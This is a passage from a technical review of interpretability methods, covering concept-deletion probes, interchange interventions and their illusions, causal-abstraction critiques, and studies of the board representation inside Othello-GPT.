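| D | 1 | −3 | no | 2 |

The sign of p always gives the right label, so a probe could ignore m. But many linear classifiers, including the support vector machines that Elazar and colleagues used, are trained to keep the boundary between the two classes far from the nearest examples. If the probe uses p alone, the nearest inputs, A and C, are at distance 1 from the boundary. If it uses m + p, all four inputs are at distance √2, or about 1.41, so training selects m + p. Deleting that direction replaces m with (m − p)/2, which is 0 for A and C. The model can no longer answer for those two inputs, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model used the property.

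Kumar and colleagues then tested classifiers built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the property to be deleted was the presence of negation words such as "never". They first trained it on data in which this property didn't vary, so the property couldn't help it detect contradictions. Iterative deletion should therefore have left the classifier unharmed, but whenever the deletion data contained a correlation between negation and contradiction, it ended up guessing at random. On two collections of tweets, with the writer's gender and race as the properties, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task, partial deletion made the classifier more sensitive to the property than it had been at the start.

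They found the opposite fault in adversarial removal, which trains a network to do its task while preventing a second classifier from reading the property. For contradictions, this method reduced the network's reliance on negation words but did not eliminate it. On the tweets, it made no significant difference.

Elazar and colleagues checked whether a deletion had removed too much by attaching the correct label to each cleaned activation and retraining the output layer. Accuracy rose to 97% for coarse tags but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had clearly removed other information too. The check is lenient, because attaching correct labels helped the retrained model by 3 or 4 points even when nothing had been deleted. Damage to correlated features would make a model seem to use a property that it ignores. This possibility casts doubt on the positive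 results in the table, but it can't easily explain why deleting phrase boundaries did no harm.

### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

A probe's direction can thus mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. For example, in *Decodability is Not Causality*, the components with the largest weights in the truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct were mostly different from those with the most influence on the model's answers. But deleting the probe's direction as a whole flipped 18% of the answers.

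The 16 components with the largest probe weights flipped only 6% of answers. A second set of 16, chosen by both probe weight and how active each component was, flipped 17.6% and shared only three components with the first. Some of the mismatch between probe and model therefore came from ranking components by weight alone. But some of it was real, because 16 components that ranked high in both the probe and influence on the output flipped 12% of answers while shifting the probe's reading by only 5%. The 16 with the largest weights shifted the reading by 16% but flipped half as many answers.

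The deletion mainly made the model more likely to answer "false", so a flipped answer also doesn't show that the model lost information about what was true. The experimenters had instructed Gemma to answer deceptively, and in one test, 86 of 90 flips went from "true" to "false". The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The experiments cover only one layer of one model, which is too little to estimate how common such mixed probe directions are.

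### Swaps that open a new route

Instead of deleting information, an experimenter can swap in the value from another input. To swap along a direction v of length 1, one runs the model on input B and replaces its activation with

h̃ = h_B + ((h_A − h_B)·v) v

where h_A is the activation for input A. If v encodes the property, the model should now behave as though B had A's value for it. One method, distributed alignment search, finds v by training it until the swaps change the output as intended.

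Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a swap can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The input affects the output only through h₃. The first number, h₁, varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, would affect the output but is always zero. Suppose A is the input 5 and B is the input 1, and we swap A's value into B along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2. B's hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The swap has turned the difference in h₁ into a change in h₂, and the output is the same as if we had swapped h₃. Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone would not change the output.

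Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the name order in that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

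| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the effect depended mostly on a part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores, and swapping the MLP's entire activation didn't transfer the name order. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so a successful trained swap doesn't show that the model learned to use that direction.

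In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend distributed alignment search, which several of them developed. They object to calling these effects illusions because activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore. They also point out that the MLP swap changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, so one component that shifts the preference by almost half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer.

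Wu and colleagues also applied the test to the copying network. When they removed the disconnected part from the h₃ direction, the swap gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine failed the test. But removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues did not restore its length to 1. With the length restored, the swap gives 5 along both the h₃ direction and the misleading one. Without that step, the misleading direction gives 2.6. The test therefore can't tell the two directions apart in this network, whether or not the length is restored. The stronger evidence about GPT-2 is that swapping the whole MLP activation failed to transfer the name order. If the MLP had been passing it on, that swap should have worked, unless two signals inside the MLP cancelled each other, which Makelov and colleagues consider unlikely.

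### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Swaps can also test whether a network follows a whole algorithm. An experimenter chooses an intermediate value in the algorithm and trains an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites the activation as a new list of numbers. Some of these numbers are supposed to hold the intermediate value. The experimenter replaces them with the corresponding numbers from another input, converts the list back into an activation with φ⁻¹, and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm would after the same swap. If the scores are high enough, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

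Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations, so φ can in principle identify the input and look up the algorithm's intermediate value. It also assumes that for every possible answer, some activation makes the network give that answer, so φ⁻¹ can turn the swapped list into an activation that produces the required answer. The network doesn't need to compute the intermediate value for the map to exist. The remaining assumptions are mild, for instance that the network has enough neurons to match the steps of the algorithm.

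Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models, using the task of predicting "Mary". The algorithm's intermediate value was the order of the names. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, even when the weights were still random. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

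This causal test has the same problem as a probe that learns its target. A strong probe can compute the target from any activation that identifies the input, and a strong alignment map can compute the algorithm's intermediate value in the same way. The map also learns which activations produce which answers. Training rewards it for matching the algorithm, whether the computation happens in the network or in the map. The result also depends on the assumption that Pimentel and colleagues made about probes, that activations preserve the input. Observing the model's output therefore doesn't remove the problem if the experimenter has trained the edit to produce the expected output.

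Sutter and colleagues mention familiar remedies, such as controlling for memorisation with selectivity and weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, but they see no principled way to choose that balance. Testing the map on new inputs is more practical. The nonlinear map failed when the names in the test sentences had not occurred in training. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists for a given set of inputs, not that training can find one that works on others.

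Another option is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, which suggests that linear maps may miss few causal variables. But this restriction can still allow false results. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model that correctly matches "is" and "are" to singular and plural subjects. They imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. A swap along a direction halfway between this neuron and the model's direction for number can then make the subject's gender change the verb. By the usual test, the model would appear to follow a rule under which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

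In real models, they found such false features by training linear maps on grammatical agreement and on two-digit addition. The model normally uses the direction for number, unlike the silent h₂ in the copying network, so checking for inactive directions wouldn't expose the error. For the residual-stream direction in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues had evidence that didn't depend on the swap. The attention heads that signal the name order write to that direction, which lies close to the one that most strongly affects which name the later heads attend to.

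## Othello: reading and editing the board inside a game model

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with four discs on the centre squares, and Black moves first. A player must place each disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no such move passes.

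Suppose Black opens at C5. The white disc on D5 lies between C5 and a black disc on E5, so it turns black. White can reply at C6, which traps D5 on the diagonal between C6 and a white disc on E4, and D5 turns white again. The written record of this game is "C5, C6", which omits D5 even though the disc there has changed colour twice. Reconstructing the board from such a record requires working out the flips, and a single move can flip discs along several lines.

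In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on such records. It has eight layers, activations of 512 numbers, and 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, only to predict the next move. They gave it no board or rules, so it had to learn even that C4 is next to B4 from the games.

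On new games, the model's top choice was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top choice was illegal in 0.02% of positions. This measure is lenient because it counts only the top choice. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability on illegal moves rises to 7.1% near the end of a game.

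### Linear and nonlinear probes disagree

Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong after each layer. Always answering "empty" would give an error of 47%.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, trained | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
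| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

The best linear probe mislabelled about 13 of the 64 squares, and the best nonlinear probe about one. On the untrained network, adding a hidden layer to the probe lowered the error by less than three points. The nonlinear probe therefore could not compute the board from the information about moves that random layers pass on. Li and colleagues also trained a model on only about 140,000 championship games. This model made illegal moves more often, in 5.17% of positions, and the best probe's error was higher, at 9.4%.

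Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way". But the trained network might instead linearly represent features from which the board can be computed, with the probe's hidden layer performing the last step. Comparison with an untrained network can't rule this out, because an untrained network wouldn't contain those features. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still gives this caution about the nonlinear probes. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, recalls that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted at the time that the underlying representation was linear and the probe was computing on top of it, while Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original study, expected a truly nonlinear representation.

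### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Olah's prediction was right. Nanda noticed a neuron in layer 5 that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 when Black was to move, and to the opposite colours when White was to move. This pattern made sense if the model recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty instead of black, white or empty. With the new labels, a linear probe on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, or about one wrong square in every four boards, compared with 75.0% for the old labels. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer model and found almost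 the same difference, 99.5% against 75.8% at best.

The two labellings contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. To see why a linear probe can read only one of them, write each quantity as plus or minus one. Let r be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The absolute colour s, which is +1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product of the two:

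s = r · t

| Relative colour r | Turn t | Absolute colour s |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (mine) | +1 (Black) | +1 (black) |
| −1 (yours) | −1 (White) | +1 (black) |
| +1 (mine) | −1 (White) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (yours) | +1 (Black) | −1 (white) |

Suppose an activation represents r and t linearly. A linear probe can then compute any score of the form D = ur + vt + c, where D must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores in the first two rows add up to 2c, which must be positive, but the scores in the last two rows also add up to 2c, which must be negative. No weights can satisfy both conditions, for the same reason that no linear score could recover the last digit of a sum from the raw digits.

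A nonlinear probe needs just two hidden units for each square:

s = ReLU(r + t) + ReLU(−r − t) − 1

When r and t are equal, one of the units outputs 2 and the result is +1. When they differ, both output 0 and the result is −1. Nanda suspected that the original nonlinear probe had learned something like this. If so, the probe did only a small part of the computation, translating "mine" into "black" after the network had accounted for the flips.

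The probes support this account. Nanda trained two linear probes to label squares black, white or empty, one on positions with Black to move and the other on positions with White to move. Each was highly accurate on its own positions, and their colour directions were nearly opposite. A single linear probe trained on all positions must use one direction for both, so the two largely cancel out.

The relative labels also suit the task better. If every disc changes colour and the other player is to move, the legal moves stay the same, so the model can apply one rule to the relative labels for both players. With absolute colours, it would have to combine each square's colour with whose turn it is before applying the rule. Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of labels as "projecting our preconceptions" onto the model. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the experimenter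 chose the wrong variable.

One of their baselines, a linear probe on an untrained network, is hard to trust because it scored 34% to 37%, worse than always answering "empty" and far below the 73% that Li and colleagues had found. Their baseline that picks the most common label for each square at each point in the game is a better comparison, and it scored 61.8%.

### Rewriting one square

Li and colleagues then changed the board that the probe read and checked whether the predicted moves changed with it. They took the nonlinear probe and ran its training procedure in reverse. In training, the activation h stays fixed while the probe's weights change. In the edit, the weights stay fixed and the activation changes,

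h ← h − α ∂L(probe(h), B′)/∂h

where B′ is the board with one square altered, L is the probe's loss and α is the step size. Several such steps move the activation until the probe reads B′.

They made the edit only at the last position in the move list, where the model predicts the next move, and repeated it after every layer from the fourth to the eighth. Later layers still bring in information from before the change, which tends to undo a single edit. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its old colour, and the disc kept its new colour only after further edits. Starting earlier disturbed layers that had not yet formed a reliable representation of the board, while starting very late left too few layers to process the change.

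The test compares the model's N most probable moves with the N legal moves on the altered board, and counts both illegal moves in the model's list and legal moves missing from it. Each illegal move displaces a legal one, so it counts as two errors. Without an edit, the model averaged 2.68 errors because it was still predicting moves for the original board. After the edit, it averaged 0.12, so at most 6% of the 1,000 test positions had any error.

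The relative-colour probe allows a much simpler edit. Each label of each square has a direction w in the activation, and Nanda and colleagues just added a multiple of it at every layer:

h ← h + αw

The researchers added the direction for "mine" on a square to turn the opponent's disc there into the player's own, and the direction for "empty" to remove a disc. The table gives the average errors for both methods.

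| Edit | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient, boards that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Vector addition, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Vector addition, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

No legal game leads to the unreachable boards, so Othello-GPT can't have learned from its training games which moves are legal on them, and the edit can't have worked by turning the activation into one from another game. The layers after the edit evidently apply something like the rules of Othello to whatever board the activation represents.

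Li and colleagues also changed squares one at a time and recorded the effect on the probability of a particular move. For the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. If a move trapped several discs in a row, only the disc next to the new one had an effect. This follows from the rules, because when a disc further along the row changes sides, it can close off a shorter row and keep the move legal. When a move trapped discs along two lines, editing one line did not cancel the prediction, because the other was enough to keep the move legal.

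In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) changed several squares at once by adding several vectors, and errors again fell almost to zero. But they tried every combination of ten strengths for each test position, which makes a good result easier to find.

### How far the edits settle the question of use

Probes could read phrase boundaries in BERT's final layer, but deleting them didn't make BERT's predictions worse. In Othello-GPT's middle layers, editing the representation of the board changes the predicted moves, so the model uses it. The edits are also evidence against the idea that the model predicts moves directly from patterns in the move list, since the move list was the same before and after each edit.

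General damage to the activations is also an implausible explanation. A random change to Othello-GPT might spoil its predictions, but it would be very unlikely to produce the exact set of legal moves for a particular altered board in each of a thousand cases.

The objection that Makelov and colleagues raised against trained swaps also applies less to the search for the edit in the Othello experiments. The edit's direction came from the probe, which was trained without using the model's predictions. The experimenters chose the edit's strength and layers by looking at the results, but a few such settings can't encode the legal moves for a thousand boards.

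It is less clear how closely an edited run resembles a normal one. Pushing the activation at all eight layers is a strong intervention, and *MetaOthello* (2026), which repeated the vector edit on related models, warns that it may "over-intervene". Nanda's first edits, which changed a single layer, were weaker. In his illustration, a newly legal move's log probability might rise from −11 to −4 (about 0.002% to 2%), while ordinary legal moves are near −2 (about 14%). The model clearly responds to the board at that layer, but it may also be using copies or partial results from other layers.

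*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for a second copy of the board state within one layer. Deleting the probe's two directions for a square after layer 5 reduced the accuracy of a retrained linear probe from 99.4% to 33%. In BERT, removing coarse grammar tags required deleting 264 directions. The 33% figure is slightly odd, since a probe that always answered "empty" should get about half the squares right unless the test gave the three labels equal weight. Still, the result suggests that this layer has no second copy that a linear probe can read, though there could be a nonlinear copy or one in another layer.

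How much the model uses its representation of the board also depends on the layer. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and compared the model's output with its output for a game that really led to the target board. Their edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, although the probe was about as accurate there as anywhere. Presumably the model has already used the board by then, and the representation simply remains in the residual stream.

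The gap between reading the board and changing predictions by editing it was even wider in a model with one layer and one attention head. The model chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe read its board with roughly 91% accuracy, but editing the board did not change its predictions in the expected way. The probe reads the activation after the model's only layer, and the only step left is the matrix that turns the activation into scores for moves. That matrix takes weighted sums, but whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, so the model must choose its moves in some other way. A model with four layers and one head responded to edits much as the eight-layer model did.

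### A floor that leaves out the flips

Part of the board is easy to predict from the move list, so the probe's 99.6% accuracy is not decisive. A square that appears in the list always has a disc on it, and the disc often still has the colour of the player who placed it. A probe could therefore score well even if the network did not work out flips.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures how much such simple information explains. One first has to choose a restricted description O of the input I, which contains what is easily available. The floor is the share of the variation in the target T that the best possible predictor could explain from O, and the ceiling is the share it could explain from the whole input:

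floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in the target once O is known, and E averages it over inputs. If O determines the target completely, nothing remains and the floor is 1. If O is irrelevant, the floor is 0. A probe's score then becomes a share of the headroom:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

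A share of 0 means that the probe did no better than the simple description, and a share of 1 means that it recovered everything the input determines. Headroom can disappear if the target hardly depends on anything outside O, which raises the floor, or if the input doesn't determine the rest, which lowers the ceiling. The ceiling can't fall in Othello, because the moves determine the board exactly. For categories such as disc colours, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance, so the ceiling is 1.

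Garg estimates the floor by training several kinds of predictor on O and keeping the best. For Othello, Garg uses three versions of O. The smallest contains only the square and the move number. The next adds whether anyone has played on the square in the last four moves, and how far the square is from the latest move. The fullest also records whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped.

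| What the floor includes | Floor accuracy | Linear, black/white | Nonlinear, black/white | Linear, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Also recent moves | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc | 0.80 | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The last three columns give the share of the headroom that each probe recovered. The linear black/white probe had an accuracy of 0.74, so its share against the fullest description is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or −30%. Someone who ignored every flip would label the board more accurately than this probe. Against the smallest description, the same accuracy would have looked like a modest success. For mine and yours, the floor from the fullest description was 0.81, and the linear probe reached 0.99.

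The best linear predictor given who had placed each disc, but not which discs had flipped, got 80% of the mine/yours labels right. A linear probe on the activations got nearly all of them right. This is evidence that the model computed the board, since only the network could have worked out the effect of the flips before the probe was applied.

The negative share means only that a linear probe for absolute colour gives no evidence that the network computes flips. The activations do contain the board, since the mine/yours probe read it from the same network. The nonlinear probe's 45% is also weak evidence about the model, because Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and describes the resulting accuracies as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe got 98.3% of squares right, which would be roughly nine tenths of the headroom above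 the same floor, although the test positions differed.

The choice of O also matters. Garg acknowledges that a description which roughly approximated the flips would raise the floor and lower every share. One such description might be a rule of thumb based on how many later moves landed near a disc, but it would have to be very good to explain an accuracy of 99%. The method also can't show whether the model uses the information a probe reads, because it never changes an activation, and Garg presents it as a complement to interventions. The same calculation applies to other targets, and Garg uses it on probes that read the locations of named places.

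### Board geometry in the activations

The weights of a linear probe give each square its own direction, and nothing in the training forces neighbouring squares to have similar directions. When Li and colleagues plotted these directions for the trained model, they saw something like the board's grid. But the untrained network also produced a jumbled version of the grid, so some of the pattern must come from the games and the probing method.

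Lee and colleagues tested this more carefully. An ordinary linear probe for the board has 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions. They replaced these with one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label, and scored every combination as

score(square, label) = rᵀ B f

where B is a matrix that the probe calculates from the activation by weighted sums. With 52 numbers for each square and two for each label, this probe was still 99% accurate and needed just over half as many weights. About 60% of the squares whose vectors were closest together were also next to each other on the board.

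For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations. They gave each combination of square and label a random vector, then added up the 64 vectors that described a board. This probe also reached 99% accuracy, so accuracy alone couldn't distinguish Othello-GPT from a random code, but the geometry of the square vectors could. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were for Othello-GPT, and 24% for the random code. The 24% reflects regularities in the boards, since it dropped to 3% when the labels on the squares were independent of one another. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model itself keeps separate vectors for squares and colours.

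A 2025 re-examination compared the internal representations of several language models without training a probe. The models differed in design and size but were all trained on Othello games, and the comparison used methods first developed for matching word vectors between languages. In some cases, these methods identified the right positions on the board with up to 99% accuracy without any labelled examples, so the result can't be due to a probe learning the answer. But matching each move to its place on the board is easier than working out who owns each disc after the flips, and models trained on the same games could represent positions similarly simply because certain moves tend to occur together. The evidence that Othello-GPT tracks the colours still comes mainly from the relative-colour probe and the edits.

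## Othello: how the board is computed, and where the model fails

The edits show that the board in Othello-GPT's middle layers affects its moves, but not how the model computes that board from the list of moves. Othello-GPT can't replay a whole game move by move, as a person would, because each update depends on the previous board and the model has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues point out that it would need as many layers as the longest game has moves, which is 60. Attention gives each layer access to earlier positions in the move list, but only to what lower layers have computed there. If the board is complete only after the sixth layer, the first six layers must build it from unfinished boards.

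Any square in the move list is occupied, and attention heads in the first layer spread this information to later positions. Nanda and colleagues' probe told empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy just before this step and 98.9% just after it. The model takes several more layers to work out who owns each disc. A linear probe can also read which discs the latest move flipped, and the model uses this information. When the researchers edited it for one disc, the predicted moves had an average of 0.49 errors against the altered board, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

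### A rule for one line of squares

A 2024 reverse-engineering project proposed that Othello-GPT computes the board using many local rules, each covering a few squares. A working note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one such rule for B4, C4 and D4, the three squares running inwards from A4 on the edge. If A4 is the latest move and B4 and C4 are both occupied, a neuron in the second layer pushes the model towards labelling all three squares "yours", meaning that they belong to the opponent of the player about to move. This is often correct, because that opponent has just played A4 and may have captured discs along the line.

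The vector for the token A4 helps activate this neuron directly, and so does a first-layer neuron that detects A4. Three attention heads in the first layer carry information about whether B4 came earlier in the list. If B4 didn't, another first-layer neuron activates and suppresses the rule. The note doesn't trace how the model checks C4.

In 13 of the 50 games examined, the move at A4 did not leave both B4 and C4 as "yours". In six of these games, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron did not fire. In the other seven, at least one square was "mine", but the neuron fired anyway and pushed the model's representation of the board in the wrong direction. The correct reading appeared by the fifth layer.

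Even in the game that led to its discovery, the rule accounts for only about 22% of the change that moved C4 from undecided to "yours". The neuron supplied about 37% of that change, and about 60% of the neuron's activation came from the signal that A4 had been played (0.37 × 0.60 ≈ 0.22). The idea that the model computes its board from very many such rules is only a conjecture in the note.

Researchers in the wider project also found neurons in later layers that detect the arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and about three quarters of them each had a neuron that detected the arrangement almost perfectly. But silencing these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the move by only about 1.5% on average. The researchers' best guess was that the model uses a collection of independent rules, though they couldn't rule out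 that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

That distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because an ordinary program that checks every square in turn would look like a mass of unrelated checks if a network ran them all at once. Calling the checks an algorithm should require a short description that generates them all, such as a single flipping rule applied everywhere. The A4 rule doesn't fit such a description well, because it ignores who owns B4 and C4, and the project did not find the same rule shifted to other parts of the board. Either way, the model's own layers compute the flips, so the dispute doesn't weaken the case that the probe reads something the model computed.

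### Copied colours and flipping neurons

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, studied what the attention heads contribute. Most heads attend only to one player's moves, selecting positions an even or an odd number of steps back. Maar proposed that these heads copy each square's colour from earlier positions, with more weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the square. In one game, the model had the wrong colour for D3 at move 18. At move 19, attention apparently corrected the error by copying information about a flip at move 16. Averaging over several unfinished boards can thus compensate for mistakes in any one of them.

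To test this, Maar reduced the activations to a few directions, mainly those for colour and for recent flips, and recomputed what the attention layers would write. Over 64,000 games, the resulting colours matched those from the full activations for 81.8% of occupied squares. Using the flip direction without the colour directions gave nearly as good a match, at 76.8%. Maar calls the copying account a rough approximation.

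Attention heads that find a player's moves by counting steps should be less reliable after a pass, because the same player then moves twice in a row and the move list doesn't mark the pass. Their attention patterns are almost the same in every game, so they don't seem to adjust for passes. Garg found that the model's predicted move was legal in 99.94% of positions overall and in 98.67% of positions after a pass, so the error rate after a pass was about twenty times the overall rate. That fits the copying account, although Garg didn't trace the errors to these heads.

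Maar also tested whether particular neurons carry out particular flips. Maar described the flips with rules, each specifying a direction, the number of discs to flip and the "yours" disc at the end of the row, and assigned neurons to the rules for which they were clearly more active. For each move, Maar then replaced every neuron's activation with its average, except for neurons whose rules applied, and checked whether the same discs still flipped. Keeping those neurons preserved the flips no better than replacing all the neurons, except in later layers, where many neurons had been left alone.

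Maar had expected the test to succeed and regards the failure as "mild evidence against" the local-rules account. The post adds that the test covered a narrow set of rules and that the code may contain a bug. The A4 rule would not have qualified for the test, since it doesn't depend on the colours of the discs in the row. If the model computes the board from many inexact rules that correct one another, keeping only the neurons that match exact rules should fail. The result is therefore evidence mainly against the view that each flip has its own few neurons.

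*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* fitted a decision tree to every neuron. Each tree predicted the neuron's activation from the true board, the latest move and the flipped discs, using at most four yes-or-no questions. In layer 5, the sixth of eight, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees' predictions barely reduced the model's accuracy on legal moves, while removing the neurons reduced it sharply.

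The experimenters then silenced the neurons whose trees matched one arrangement that makes a move legal. For the 48 squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell by 6.2 percentage points when it was legal through that arrangement, and by 3.1 points when it was legal through a different one. This suggests the neurons are partly specific to their arrangement. Other mechanisms must also contribute, because the move usually kept much of its probability. Most of the neurons that the trees describe well are in the layers that turn the board into moves, so the trees reveal much less about how earlier layers work out which discs flip.

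### Legal moves before a complete board

If the model always derived its moves from a finished board, the board should be complete before the correct moves appear. To test this, Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the probe labelled all 64 squares correctly and the earliest layer at which the N highest-scoring moves were the N legal ones. They scored the moves at each layer by applying the model's final matrix to that layer's activations, skipping the remaining layers. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared before the board was complete, and this happened more often as the game went on.

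Requiring a complete board is strict, since a move's legality depends on only a few squares. But the pattern persisted when the researchers required only 90% of the squares, or only the squares that made the legal moves legal. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move.

The model still responds to the board at this stage. After edits to positions beyond move 30, its predictions had 0.11 errors on average, compared with 1.99 without an edit. The model may run a shortcut and a board-based computation in parallel, or its early layers may produce a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board. In either case, a successful edit shows that the board can change the predicted moves, but not that the unedited model needed the board to predict them.

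The probe's accuracy also falls late in the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the shortcuts make a perfect board unnecessary, or whether the model learned the shortcuts because the board is hard for it to compute.

### Two histories that lead to the same state

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares move histories with each other, whereas a probe reads each history separately. Its compression test takes two histories that lead to the same board, so exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The model fails if it accepts a continuation after one history and rejects it after the other. It accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

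The distinction test compares two lists that lead to different boards by finding continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after only that list. Precision is the share of the continuations the model accepts after only one list that really are legal after only one.

Both tests use long continuations because a single next move may reveal very little. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which each of seven columns holds 1,000 discs and play continues until the grid is full. A model that always gives every column the same probability has no information about the grid, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

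They applied the tests to the two Othello models of Li and colleagues and to new models trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. A taxi model receives a starting point, a destination and the compass direction of each step so far, and learns to predict the next direction. The scores are percentages.

| Model and training data | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
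| Othello, random games | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Othello, championship games | 0 | 65 | 27 |
| Taxi, random walks | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with simulated traffic | 5 | 37 | 24 |

The Othello model trained on random games, which most of the probing work uses, passes the compression test almost perfectly, while the model trained on championship games fails it completely. Vafa and colleagues say that the two models scored similarly on earlier tests, although Li and colleagues had already found that the championship model made more illegal moves and that probes on it were less accurate.

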